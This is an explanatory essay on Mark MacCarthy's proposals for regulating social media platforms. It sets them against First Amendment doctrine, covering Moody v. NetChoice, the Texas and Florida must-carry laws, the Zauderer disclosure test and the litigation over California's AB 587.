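# Mark MacCarthy on First Amendment limits to regulating digital platforms and AI

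## Who Mark MacCarthy is and the free speech tests his rules must pass

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Technology companies and their trade groups have used it to block or delay many state laws on social media, so anyone who wants to regulate digital platforms in the United States has to plan around it. Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar at Georgetown University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, wants far more public regulation of digital companies. He treats free speech law as a limit on the form regulation can take. His proposals include disclosure duties for social media companies, a specialized regulator and a liability rule for chatbots.

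MacCarthy has worked both for regulators and for the companies they regulate. According to his Brookings staff profile, *Mark MacCarthy*, he holds a doctorate in philosophy from Indiana University and a master's degree in economics from Notre Dame. In government, he was an analyst at the federal workplace safety agency and a staff member of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, where he handled telecommunications, broadcasting and cable. In industry, he ran the Washington office of the broadcaster Capital Cities/ABC, was a senior vice president at the payments company Visa, and headed public policy at the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group. According to the reviewer in Just Security's *An Optimist's Guide to Reining In Big Tech*, MacCarthy acknowledges in his 2023 book that part of his industry work was resisting regulation, but does not reveal whether he regrets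 it.

In *Regulating Digital Industries*, MacCarthy (2023) argued that competition, privacy and free speech online are connected goals, and that Congress should create one dedicated agency to pursue all three and settle conflicts between them. At the book's launch event (Brookings, *Regulating Digital Industries*, 2023), he listed the industries as search, electronic commerce, social media, mobile apps and advertising technology. He said people need these services to take part fully in social, economic and political life, and that each market tends toward a single supplier because customers want to be where their friends, family and merchants already are. He did not expect antitrust suits alone to fix this. MacCarthy was a congressional aide when the government broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in the 1980s, and he concluded from it that a breakup needs years of supervision. A federal judge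 supervised that one for twelve years, with help from the Justice Department, the Federal Communications Commission and state regulators.

MacCarthy objects that social media carry too much hate speech, disinformation and material that harms children. He also objects that companies moderate content (decide what to remove, rank, label or limit) in ways that users can't see or hold to account. As the Just Security reviewer pointed out, many Republicans want platforms to leave more content up and many Democrats want them to take more down, so a compromise on content rules is hard to reach even before a court reviews one. MacCarthy would let companies choose their own rules but regulate how they run their moderation. As he later put it, a social media company should "say what it will do and do what it ...".

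A blunter approach would be to order the companies to reduce the amount of harmful material they carry. In Brookings' *Transparency is essential for effective social media regulation*, MacCarthy recalls a government official suggesting something like this. The official said that governments don't make polluters describe their pollution control equipment; they set emission levels and require companies to meet them. MacCarthy thought the analogy was good up to a point. Social media companies' conduct does harm other people, and the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, suffered far more from hate speech on Facebook than Facebook did. But he wrote that controls on speech constantly risk removing good speech along with bad, and that in the United States the Constitution would constrain a ban on hate speech or disinformation.

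MacCarthy (2020) put the legal point more strongly in an earlier working paper, *Transparency Requirements for Digital Social Media Platforms*. He described American free speech law as "uniformly hostile toward content-based regulation" and concluded that it probably prevents the government from ordering the removal of legal content. Other democracies have more room to regulate content. A 2017 German law, for example, requires platforms to take down material illegal under a wide range of German statutes.

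### Whose speech a platform law restricts

The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies, so a user whose post Facebook deletes has no First Amendment claim against Facebook. The Constitutional Accountability Center wrote in *Free Speech in the Digital Age* (2020) that social media companies have a legal right to delete whatever they choose. But when a legislature tells Facebook what to delete or keep, the government is acting, and the First Amendment applies.

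Users can then object because they speak and read on these services. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a state could not bar registered sex offenders from social media. The companies can also object, even though most of what they carry is other people's words, by claiming editorial discretion, a publisher's protected freedom to choose and arrange the speech it presents. A newspaper editor expresses something by printing one stranger's letter and rejecting another's, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to platforms that select and order posts in a curated feed.

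That protection does not cover everything a platform does. The Congressional Research Service, in *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026), reports that the Court contrasted Facebook's News Feed, which might be an expressive product, with the delivery of direct messages, which might not be. So a lawyer defending a platform law can sometimes argue that it does not affect the company's own speech. If that argument fails, the outcome depends heavily on which test the judge applies.

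### The tests

A content-based law applies to speech because of its topic or message, while a content-neutral law applies whatever the speaker says. A law can be neutral even if an official must read the speech to apply it. In a 2022 case from Austin, Texas, the Supreme Court treated special rules for billboards that advertise things located elsewhere as content-neutral, because the rules depended on location and singled out no subject. But a neutrally worded law is still treated as content-based if its purpose is to target a topic or message. MacCarthy applies this distinction to his suggestion that Congress exempt platforms from antitrust law so that they can agree on a voluntary code for speech. He argued that an exemption open to any code would be neutral, while one available only for standards against content that praises diversity programs would be unconstitutional.

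Content-based laws generally face strict scrutiny. Courts presume such a law unconstitutional, and the government must prove that it pursues a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Laws often fail the second requirement. In 2025 a federal trial court in Arkansas assumed that the state had a compelling interest in preventing self-harm, but faulted a law on online content promoting suicide because the state had not shown why its existing criminal law against encouraging suicide would not be enough.

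MacCarthy's word "uniformly" is a little too strong. Courts allow governments to restrict a few historic categories of speech, such as fraud, defamation and obscenity. In 2025 Congress also ordered platforms to remove intimate images published without consent when the person shown asks. But his conclusion was about *legal* content, and most hate speech is legal in the United States.

Intermediate scrutiny is the usual test for content-neutral laws. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, though it need not be the least restrictive option.

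A 2025 decision on a California statute about children's accounts, described by the Congressional Research Service, shows how much this difference matters. One provision limited, by default, children's ability to see how many people had liked a post. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this provision restricted speech based on its content and applied strict scrutiny. It found the provision probably unconstitutional because the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. Another provision made children's accounts private by default, so that only existing contacts could see or answer a child's posts. Because that rule applied whatever the posts said, the court used intermediate scrutiny and found it probably constitutional.

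Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech, but they make a lenient exception for commercial disclosure. Under the Zauderer test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising, the government may require a business to give factual and uncontroversial information about its goods or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a sufficient state interest and not unduly burdensome. Appeals courts differ over what "uncontroversial" means. The Ninth Circuit has found a warning controversial because reputable scientific sources disagreed about it, while the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has looked at whether the topic itself is controversial.

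A facial challenge is a lawsuit to strike down an entire law, not just its application to one party. In speech cases, the challenger can win by showing that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. This takes a great deal of evidence when the law covers many different online services. If the law survives a facial challenge, a company can still win a later case by showing that the law is unconstitutional as applied to the company's own speech.

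### One aim, three laws

Suppose a state legislature wants less hate speech on social media and has three bills in front of it.

The first bill orders large platforms to delete posts that vilify people for their race, religion or another listed trait. To enforce it, an official has to read a post and judge the idea in it, so the bill is content-based and would face strict scrutiny. Users whose posts disappear could sue, and so could the platforms, since the bill dictates what their feeds may contain. The state's strongest argument would be that it has a compelling interest in protecting minorities from abuse. A judge might well accept this, and the Constitutional Accountability Center argues that courts may take account of harm to constitutional values such as equality. The bill would probably still fail, because the state would have to show that laws against threats and harassment, filters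 that users control, and public education could not achieve the same goal. In 2024, a trial judge found the same problem in a Texas statute that made platforms filter several kinds of content away from minors, including content promoting bullying and harassment. The judge called the requirement "as content based as it gets" and blocked it. The appeals court later upheld that outcome on a different ground, that federal law overrides the state's rule.

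The legislature could narrow the ban to true threats and incitement, which the First Amendment does not protect. But much hateful material threatens nobody in particular and would stay up.

The second bill lets a user forward any post to no more than, say, five groups a day. The limit applies equally to a recipe and a slur, so the bill is content-neutral on its wording and should face intermediate scrutiny. But if the sponsors say in debate that they want less hate speech, challengers will argue that the neutral wording hides a content-based purpose and that the state's interest is related to suppressing speech. The legislature would need some other reason for the cap, such as sparing users large numbers of unwanted messages, and evidence that the reason is real.

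It would also have to defend the cap's breadth, because the cap would slow down flood warnings and charity appeals as well as abuse. The rulings so far are mixed. California's private default survived even though it narrows a child's audience. In Arkansas, the trial court that considered a ban on addictive design features thought the state could probably prohibit infinite scroll, the endless loading of new posts, but objected to extending the ban to the features people use to like, share and comment. The court reasoned that removing those features would burden the speech of the many users who are not addicted to them. A forwarding cap limits sharing without abolishing it, so it falls somewhere between these two cases.

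Scholars have not settled the question either. Tam, in *Protecting Free Speech While Moderating Content on Social Media Platforms*, proposes a limit on the volume of online speech as a "time, place, and manner" restriction, the traditional term for neutral rules about when, where and how people speak. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* warns that some laws on amplification would be "flatly unconstitutional". A generous cap with a neutral justification seems to have a fair chance of being upheld, but courts could still strike it down.

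The third bill requires each platform to publish its moderation rules. This compels speech, but only facts about the company's own service, so the Zauderer test probably applies and the bill probably passes it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reasoned in 2025 that a platform's policies may well be controversial but "the fact that they are what they are is not".

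The bill is constitutionally safe only if the legislature keeps its own views on hate speech out of the text, which is difficult for a legislature worried about hate speech. California required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that such reports force a company to give opinions as well as facts. It applied strict scrutiny and ruled against the state, and a permanent injunction ended that part of the law in 2025. New York's law on "hateful conduct" fared better because the state's highest court ruled in June 2026 that platforms can comply without referring to the state's definition of the term. The Congressional Research Service quotes the court's example of how a platform might comply, which is by announcing that it will remove nothing out of respect for free expression.

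The ban would act directly on hateful posts, but courts would almost certainly strike it down. The duty to publish would probably survive a challenge, though it would not by itself remove any posts. Any effect on hate speech would depend on how users, advertisers, researchers and the companies themselves respond to the published rules, and much of MacCarthy's program for social media relies on such responses.

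## Rules on what platforms must carry or remove

In 2021 Texas and Florida passed must-carry rules, laws that make platforms host speech they would otherwise remove. Conservatives believed that social media companies were biased against them, citing mainly the companies' removal of Donald Trump after the January 2021 riot at the Capitol.

### The Texas and Florida laws

The Texas law, HB 20, forbids large platforms to "censor" users because of their viewpoint. Law professors Langvardt and Rozenshtein explain in *The platforms should win the NetChoice content moderation cases* that almost anything that makes a post less visible counts as censorship, as does refusing to run advertisements beside it. The law makes a few exceptions, including for unlawful expression, direct incitement to crime and specific threats of violence against listed groups, but none for false statements or lawful hate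 speech. A user or the state attorney general can sue over a single violation and recover legal fees if they win, while a platform that wins must pay its own.

Florida's law, SB 7072, protects particular speakers. During a campaign, a platform may not suspend a candidate's account or change the visibility of posts by or about the candidate. It also may not restrict a "journalistic enterprise" because of what the enterprise publishes, unless the material is obscene or paid for. The law defines these enterprises only by the size of their audience and output. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, pointed out that Pornhub would qualify. Langvardt and Rozenshtein found that the candidate rule, read literally, also stops a platform from honoring a user's decision to block a candidate.

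Two trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), brought facial challenges to both laws. Trial judges blocked both, and the states appealed. The Eleventh Circuit ruled mostly for the platforms, holding that content moderation is an exercise of editorial discretion and that Florida's restrictions on it would probably fail heightened scrutiny. The Fifth Circuit ruled for Texas, holding that moderation is "not speech" at all and that, even if it were, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas. The Texas law stayed on hold for most of this dispute because, as CCIA recounts, the Supreme Court granted emergency relief in May 2022 and the Fifth Circuit later paused its own decision.

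### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court decided the two cases together on July 1, 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). All nine justices agreed to vacate both appeals court judgments because neither court had analyzed the facial challenges properly. The lower courts and the parties had concentrated on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, without working out what else the laws covered, such as direct messages, or weighing the unconstitutional applications against the rest. The Court sent the cases back for that analysis. It left both injunctions in place, according to the law firm note *SCOTUS Moody Ruling a Win for Online Platforms* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024).

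Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion then explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds, chiefly to correct the Fifth Circuit. Four justices joined all of it and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined part. Kagan relied on older cases about states forcing someone to carry unwanted speech. Florida had told newspapers to print replies from candidates they criticized, California had told a utility to enclose a consumer group's newsletter with its own, and Massachusetts had told parade organizers to admit a gay and lesbian group. The states lost all three cases. In the majority's view, Facebook and YouTube resemble the newspaper and the parade because they write standards about what they disfavor and then demote, label or remove posts accordingly. The majority thought this was true even though the platforms carry nearly everything, because the parade organizers had also been lenient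 and could still exclude the one message they objected to.

Texas had said that it wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms. The majority held that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". That aim is related to suppressing expression, so the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny, and the Court didn't need to decide whether strict scrutiny applied.

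MacCarthy wrote in a 2025 article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that in this ruling the Court had "vindicated the full First Amendment rights of social media owners." That is a little broader than the decision. The majority protected the curation of main feeds, left other services for the lower courts to examine, and struck down neither law.

Both cases went back to the lower courts, and the Florida one is heading for trial. Judge Robert Hinkle, who first blocked the Florida law in 2021, refused in June 2026 to rule for either side without a trial, according to Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026). He found it beyond genuine dispute that six platforms' standards play a significant role in what their users see, so the First Amendment protects their feeds. Techdirt attributes the need for a trial to the Supreme Court's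 demands on facial challenges. CCIA's summary of the Texas case, on a page updated in July 2026, ends with the Supreme Court's decision to send the case back.

### Common carriage and the case for must-carry rules

Supporters of the two laws often compare social media companies to common carriers, businesses such as telephone companies that must serve everyone on equal terms. Justice Clarence Thomas made the comparison in an April 2021 opinion. He suggested that if a platform merely conveys other people's speech, a law that stops it from removing users for their politics might not restrict the platform's own speech.

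Before the Supreme Court ruled, Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington, then the two Republican members of the Federal Communications Commission, made a fuller defense of HB 20 in *The First Amendment Does Not Prohibit The Government From Addressing Big Tech*. They argued that the law leaves the companies free to say whatever they like and limits only their power over what others say. They relied heavily on *Turner*, the litigation in which the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that cable systems carry local broadcast stations. Cable operators controlled the main route by which programs reached subscribers' homes, and Carr and Simington thought dominant platforms hold similar power because users can't easily leave a service that everyone else is on. They added that readers don't mistake a stranger's post for the platform's own opinion. They also argued that HB 20 deserves no more than intermediate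 scrutiny because it protects every viewpoint.

MacCarthy has a similar view of the companies' market power, but he rejected common carriage in *Justice Thomas sends a message on social media regulation*, a Brookings article written days after Thomas's opinion. He called the opinion thoughtful and agreed that it fits how people understand social media, since someone who posts on Facebook thinks of the words as their own, just as a telephone caller does. He also noted that common carriage had support on the left, where the law professors Genevieve Lakier and Nelson Tebbe had argued that users have a constitutional right to carriage on social media.

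MacCarthy took his objection from another law professor, Robert Post, who warned that common carriers would have to transmit "intolerable and oppressive" speech and might have to give up even the minimal moderation they do now. Congress couldn't fix this with content rules, because most of that speech is legal. MacCarthy wrote that Americans mostly rely on private companies to set the limits of acceptable speech, and that if social media companies cannot do so, nothing would stop their services from filling with pornography, white supremacist propaganda and disinformation.

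Langvardt and Rozenshtein predicted nearly the reverse. If a platform in Texas carried news of an incident of ethnic violence, viewpoint neutrality would require it to also carry posts that deny or applaud the incident, and to keep selling advertisements beside them. Advertisers would object, and the cheapest lawful response would be to drop the whole subject, including true reports. They note that when Canada made platforms pay news outlets for links, Meta, Facebook's owner, banned news articles from its platforms.

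Both predictions could come true on different services. A platform with few advertisers might leave everything up, while one that depends on advertising would have good reason to avoid controversy. Neither outcome helps the users Texas wanted to protect, so the practical case against HB 20 is strong even for someone who distrusts the companies.

The two professors still wanted the Supreme Court to rule narrowly. They thought the states' aims were compelling in principle and the platforms' own First Amendment interest was weak, but they would have struck down both laws for poor drafting. They thought a better law would let platforms remove apparent lies and the kinds of content that drive away revenue, and would require more than one mistaken removal before anyone could sue. It might also protect candidates but not everything said about them, and cap the share of a feed that such material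 can fill, as cable rules cap the channels set aside for local stations.

*Moody* leaves less room for a law requiring platforms to carry speech than Carr and Simington hoped. The majority treated the platforms' choices as protected expression, which undercuts Carr and Simington's view of platforms as conduits, and rejected ideological balance as a reason to override those choices. A legislature would need some other reason, perhaps that voters should be able to find a candidate's own account during an election. A court might accept that reason, or might see it as another attempt at ideological balance.

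The common carrier argument is still open, though. Lennett and Miller (2024), in *Supreme Court Unanimously Returns NetChoice Cases to Lower Courts*, report that Thomas urged the lower courts to keep considering it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that the First Amendment protects only compilations that are "inherently expressive". AEI, a Washington think tank, observed that the majority never mentioned common carriers. But a judge who accepts what the majority said about feeds would find it hard to treat them as common carriage.

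### MacCarthy's middle way

MacCarthy's 2021 commentary took broadcasting as the model for an alternative to both common carriage and complete editorial freedom. Broadcasters choose their own programs, but they must give candidates equal time and show a reasonable amount of educational programming for children. Until the 1980s, the Fairness Doctrine also required them to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views. The Federal Communications Commission deferred heavily to broadcasters' judgment and stepped in only when no reasonable person could have agreed with it.

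For social media, MacCarthy proposed a duty to represent the views of the community fairly, though no individual would have a right to be carried. As a first approximation, a platform would give each view prominence that matched how common it was among the public, regardless of what the company thought would attract the most attention. Once a company had met this duty, it could remove harmful but legal material as it pleased. He admitted that the details would be messy and that the regulator would need protection from partisan bias.

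This proposal would now be hard to defend in court. A regulator who checks whether each view is as prominent as it should be is correcting the mix of viewpoints, and the *Moody* majority rejected that purpose when Texas offered it. The comparison with broadcasting doesn't help, because courts have allowed extra regulation of broadcasters largely because they use scarce public airwaves, which websites don't. The proposal restricts companies less than HB 20 does, since they could still delete individual posts, but the constitutional problem is its aim. MacCarthy made the proposal three years before *Moody*, and his ProMarket article doesn't return to it.

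### Orders to remove

MacCarthy has been more consistent in opposing government orders to remove material. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *TWG* summarizes his 2020 working paper and describes it as a departure from the movement in many countries toward "content regulation and mandated takedowns". He preferred a legal structure for disclosure, which he hoped would restore public trust in the platforms.

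Replying to the official who compared harmful posts to pollution, MacCarthy conceded that social media companies, like polluters, impose harms on others. But he thought speech was different, for a policy reason and a constitutional one.

The policy reason, that controls catch good speech along with bad, deserves more detail than MacCarthy gave it. A regulator who caps hate speech has to define it and decide how to count it, judgments an inspector doesn't have to make when measuring the sulfur leaving a chimney. In the same Brookings commentary, while discussing what companies should report, MacCarthy noted that even the counting is unsettled, since the measure could be hateful posts as a share of all posts or views of hateful posts as a share of all views. A cap would also lead companies to delete anything doubtful if the government fined them for the hateful posts they missed and never for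 the harmless ones they deleted.

Platforms already make these mistakes when they enforce their own rules, and MacCarthy wants them to keep enforcing them, as a supporter of takedown orders could point out. But a user whose post one company deletes can usually publish it elsewhere, while a legal order would bind every large platform at once.

*Moody* strengthens MacCarthy's constitutional argument against requiring platforms to remove lawful speech. In 2020 he could rely on the principle that government may not suppress such speech. Since the 2024 decision, a platform can also argue that an order to remove posts interferes with its editorial choices, much as an order to carry them does.

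Courts are still deciding whether such orders can stand when they aim to protect children. The Texas filtering statute described earlier also covers material that promotes or glorifies eating disorders, self-harm or substance abuse, according to MediaPost's *Court Blocks Texas 'Harmful Content' Curbs, Upholds Ad-Targeting's* (2026). In *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred*, Calvert (2026) welcomed a Fifth Circuit panel's July ruling against the filtering rule but worried about a dissent by Judge James Ho, which would weaken Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. On October 28, the full Fifth Circuit vacated the panel's ruling and agreed to rehear the case (*Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, 2026).

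Even if the platforms win again because federal law overrides the state's rule, Congress could still change that law. That would bring back the First Amendment question, which matters more to MacCarthy, who wants Congress to act.

### A voluntary code

If the government can't order companies to remove lawful but harmful posts, the companies could still agree among themselves to remove them, but antitrust law is an obstacle. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, warned in December 2024 that platforms that colluded on "censorship policies" would in effect be agreeing not to compete on quality.

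In his ProMarket article, MacCarthy found Ferguson's reading of the law persuasive. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 against an engineers' society that banned competitive bidding, and in 1986 against a dentists' association that barred its members from giving patients' X-rays to insurers. Both groups had said they were protecting the public.

But MacCarthy saw no evidence that social media companies had done anything similar. They exchange information about spam, child sexual abuse material, terrorism and cyberattacks, and often reach similar decisions, but that isn't the same as a conspiracy. The Law & Economics Center (2025) at George Mason University similarly advised the commission that it would probably need evidence of an actual agreement to prove collusion, because each platform could point to its own reasons for suppressing the same content.

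MacCarthy then asked whether an open agreement would be so bad. Platforms compete for attention, and harmful material attracts it, so a company that acts alone to remove it risks losing part of its audience to one that doesn't. A common code would eliminate that pressure, so he wants Congress to consider the content-neutral antitrust exemption described earlier. The exemption wouldn't force anyone to carry or remove anything, so it avoids the main objection to both the Texas law and a takedown order.

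His television precedent doesn't entirely support him. Broadcasters kept a voluntary content code from the 1930s until the early 1980s, when they dropped it under antitrust pressure from the Justice Department. In 1990 Congress gave them a temporary antitrust exemption to deal with television violence, but they failed to act. They adopted the present ratings system only in January 1997, after Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to write guidelines if the industry did not.

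So the exemption alone achieved little, and the threat of government guidelines seems to have been what worked. A similar threat against social media companies would involve a federal agency in setting standards for lawful speech, which MacCarthy wants to avoid. Without such a threat, the companies that gain most from harmful material would have little reason to sign. If every company signed, Ferguson's worry would become more serious, because users who disliked the common rules would have few large platforms to move to.

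## Disclosure rules, a regulator and content-neutral limits

Under MacCarthy's main proposal for social media, each company would choose its own content rules, and the law would require it to publish them, report on how it enforces them and let outsiders check the reports. He described two legal routes to this in *A Consumer Protection Approach to Platform Content Moderation* (2019). Under the first, the Federal Trade Commission would treat it as an unfair practice for a platform to lack an adequate moderation program, meaning one with content rules, enforcement procedures and internal appeals. Under the second, the commission would use only its power against deception, so a platform would break the law by hiding key parts of its program or by departing from it. MacCarthy thought the first route would be more effective and the second more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. His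 later proposals mix the two, because they require platforms to have complaint and appeal procedures as well as to describe them.

### What companies would disclose, and to whom

The first kind of disclosure is to users. In his 2020 working paper, MacCarthy asked platforms to publish their content rules and the guidelines their moderators use to interpret them. A platform that removes or demotes a post would tell the user who posted it which rule it broke and why, and would let them appeal. Someone who reported a post that the platform left up would also get an explanation and could ask for a second review, which most platforms didn't offer at the time.

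The second kind is public reporting. Platforms already published many statistics, but MacCarthy thought some were misleading, such as the share of removed material that a company found before any user reported it. Suppose a platform removes 100 nude images, 95 found by its software and 5 reported by users. The company can report 95%. But if a random sample suggests that the service had 200 such images, the software caught fewer than half. MacCarthy wanted companies to estimate the total by sampling and to publish their human moderators' error rates for each type of violation.

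The third kind is access to internal data for vetted researchers, which MacCarthy called "perhaps the most important one of all" in his Brookings commentary on transparency. Researchers could check a company's own studies, such as a 2021 Twitter analysis which found that its algorithms amplified conservative politicians and news outlets more than others. In 2018, Facebook voluntarily promised data to outside academics through Social Science One, but many of the researchers who won grants were still waiting for it when MacCarthy wrote his working paper. He would require large platforms to build and pay for a secure system in which approved academics could run studies without taking users' private data out of it.

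The working paper assigns each type of information to an audience:

| Information | Public | Vetted researchers | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content rules, enforcement, complaint and appeal procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports on content moderation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data on moderation and political advertisements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical descriptions of algorithms | No | Yes | Yes |
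| Data on how the platform orders content | No | Yes | Yes |
| Personal and commercially sensitive data | No | No | Yes |

Explanations of individual decisions would go only to the users concerned. MacCarthy did not ask for source code, which he said experts widely consider irrelevant to an audit. Auditors need to know an algorithm's purpose and its most important factors, and they need enough data to compare its inputs with its outputs. By 2022 he was more open to letting researchers see identifiable personal data, under contracts that would end access for anyone who seriously violated users' privacy.

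These duties would at first apply only to the largest companies. The regulator could extend them to smaller services if users who post harmful material moved there to avoid scrutiny.

### What the regulator would decide

MacCarthy thinks a disclosure law will not work on its own. Officials from several countries reached the same conclusion in a working group whose discussions he summarized in Brookings' *Transparency is the best first step towards better digital governance* (2022). Under his plan, an agency would hold public rulemakings to decide how detailed the disclosures must be, which statistics companies must report and how they must protect privacy in the data they release. It would also decide which researchers qualify, including whether particular journalists or advocacy groups do. It could fine companies and seek injunctions.

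The regulator is also part of MacCarthy's answer to critics who think transparency is too weak. At a Georgetown symposium in 2022, one participant called it a "timid" solution. Another said that disclosure rules imply companies may do whatever they like as long as they are open about it. Critics also pointed to privacy law, where years of notices to consumers had achieved little. MacCarthy replied that a regulator would make sure the disclosures were useful, and that no other measure could work without disclosure. He expected companies to moderate better if they had to publish a report card, much as accounting rules encourage good financial conduct. Regulators could then use what they learned to improve the rules, study the results and revise them again. In the working paper he accepted that this process might eventually lead to some regulation of content, though he didn't recommend it.

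MacCarthy's reply is more convincing about the quality of the disclosures than about their effects. A regulator can force Facebook to publish an embarrassing number, but the number only matters if someone acts on it. Users may not leave over it, since he says people stay on a service because their friends and family are there. Advertisers can leave more easily, so most of the pressure would probably have to come from them and the press.

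### Counting hateful posts

MacCarthy has used the example of hate speech to show why someone has to decide what goes into a report. If users write 1,000 posts on a platform in one day and 10 are hateful, hate speech makes up 1% of posts. But if those 10 posts receive 50,000 of the day's 1 million views, it makes up 5% of views. Both figures are accurate. The first describes what users write, while the second also depends on how the platform ranks posts.

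In 2020 MacCarthy asked for both figures, because comparing them helps show whether a platform spreads bad material or holds it back. In this example the average hateful post gets 5,000 views and the average other post about 960. The gap shows researchers where to look, but it doesn't prove that the ranking algorithm is at fault, since people may be seeking out the hateful posts or sharing them with friends. In 2022 he left the choice of measure to the regulator, working with the companies and researchers. That choice affects how serious the problem looks, so a company could object if the regulator demanded only the more alarming figure, and only for hate speech.

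The definition of "hateful" raises more legal problems. Suppose 6 of the 10 posts mock a religion's teachings without attacking its followers. A platform whose rules allow such mockery would count only 4 hateful posts, or 0.4%, and would look better than a stricter rival with the same posts. MacCarthy wants common reporting standards so that researchers can compare platforms. For hate speech, that would probably require a common definition, so each company would have to publish a count based on the government's view of which posts are hateful.

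This matters under the Zauderer test, which covers only factual and uncontroversial disclosures. A company that counts violations of its own rules is reporting a fact about its business, but if it has to apply the state's definition, it is repeating a judgment that many people dispute and that it may dispute too. Courts are therefore most likely to strike down requirements for the reports that would be most useful to researchers.

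### AB 587

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, did not go as far as requiring a common definition. The law made large social media companies post their terms of service and report to the state attorney general twice a year, according to the *X Corp. v. Bonta* case page from FIRE, a free speech group. The reports had to explain how the company's policies dealt with five subjects, including racist or hateful speech, extremism, false information and foreign political interference. They also had to cover the content the company had flagged in these categories.

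X Corp., which owns the former Twitter, sued. The trial judge, William Shubb, at first refused to block the law. According to California Insider's *California and X Corp. Reach Settlement in First Amendment Dispute*, he reasoned that a connection to a controversial issue "does not make the reports themselves controversial". The Ninth Circuit disagreed in September 2024, in the strict scrutiny ruling described earlier. It reasoned that a report on these categories reveals whether a company believes they should be defined and banned. It also thought the state could have asked for less, for example by having companies disclose whether they moderated certain categories without having to define them in a public report.

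California settled in February 2025. It gave up the category reports and agreed to pay X close to $350,000 in legal fees. The duty to post terms of service survived. According to Courthouse News, so did a duty to disclose how the company responds to users' reports of violations. Eric Goldman, a law professor who opposes mandatory disclosure of editorial practices, called the statute "basically a smoldering wreck" in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* and thinks companies could still challenge what is left.

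The ruling is a problem for the second part of MacCarthy's design. He wants companies to report what they do about hate speech, disinformation and material harmful to teenagers, and to assess the risks their services create. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California rule that made businesses report whether their products could expose children to harmful content, because the rule required them to give opinions. Congress could reduce the risk by asking each company for statistics on the categories its own rules already use. That would fit the Second Circuit's condition, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that a disclosure law be "truly agnostic about the substance of the content moderation policy". But it would make it much harder to compare platforms, as MacCarthy wants to do.

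### The Zauderer test after *Moody*

Rules requiring disclosure to users have better prospects. In its 2022 ruling on the Florida law, the Eleventh Circuit applied the Zauderer test and found that the state could probably make platforms publish their standards, announce changes and show users how many people had viewed their posts. It rejected a duty to give a detailed justification for each removal. Platforms remove millions of posts a day, and the court feared they could owe billions of dollars in damages for explanations that weren't thorough enough. The Fifth Circuit found no undue burden in the similar Texas rule.

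In *The Eleventh Circuit's Acceptance of a Consumer Protection Approach to Social Media*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, MacCarthy welcomed the Florida decision. He thought a better-drafted duty to explain removals, overseen by a regulator, "would almost certainly pass" the same test. He also expected requirements for public reports, risk analyses and researcher access to pass. The later Ninth Circuit rulings suggest he was too optimistic about the reports and risk analyses.

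In *Moody* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both appeals court decisions and said much less about disclosure than about feeds. It told the lower courts to ask whether the duties to explain removals unduly burden expression, citing *Zauderer*. Just Security took this to mean that legislatures have some leeway to require factual disclosures. Public Knowledge's *Platform Regulation After the Supreme Court's NetChoice Ruling* similarly concluded that the Court had not ruled out consumer protection rules. These are fair readings, but the Court didn't uphold any particular disclosure duty, and most of Florida's weren't before it. The *Zauderer* test may also change. Justice Thomas has shown he is willing to reconsider it, according to AEI's *Social Media Platforms and Justice Thomas's Tenacity on Compelled Disclosures* (2024).

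By August 2026, when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the cases, courts had been most willing to uphold duties to disclose facts about a company's existing practices. Even a factual duty can fail if it is too burdensome. In 2026 a trial court ruled against an Arkansas law that required platforms to give parents a dashboard of their children's use, because platforms would have had to collect age information from every visitor. This objection applies less to MacCarthy's plan, since he said disclosure rules generally should not make companies collect new data. The secure system for researchers would still be expensive, and none of these rulings dealt with anything like it. In the closest case, a federal judge in March 2026 declined to block a California law requiring developers of generative AI to disclose their training data. The developer xAI has appealed.

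### The fear of pressure

Goldman's deeper objection is that officials can use disclosure rules to influence what platforms publish. In *My Amicus Brief in Moody v. NetChoice and NetChoice v. Paxton* (2023), he urged the Supreme Court to narrow the Zauderer test or at least not apply it in these cases, and warned of "new opportunities for censorship-minded regulators". A company that has to justify its decisions to an attorney general may start making decisions the attorney general will like. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press made a similar argument against AB 587, which imposed financial penalties if the state believed a company had misrepresented its standards. After the settlement, AEI's *California Finally Abandons Facets of Flawed Social-Media Mandate* (2025) described such laws as "intrusive, peek-under-the-hood government regulations".

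Others who care about editorial freedom would allow some disclosure rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute (2023) told the Supreme Court that Florida's requirement that platforms explain removals was unconstitutional but the Texas version was acceptable under *Zauderer*.

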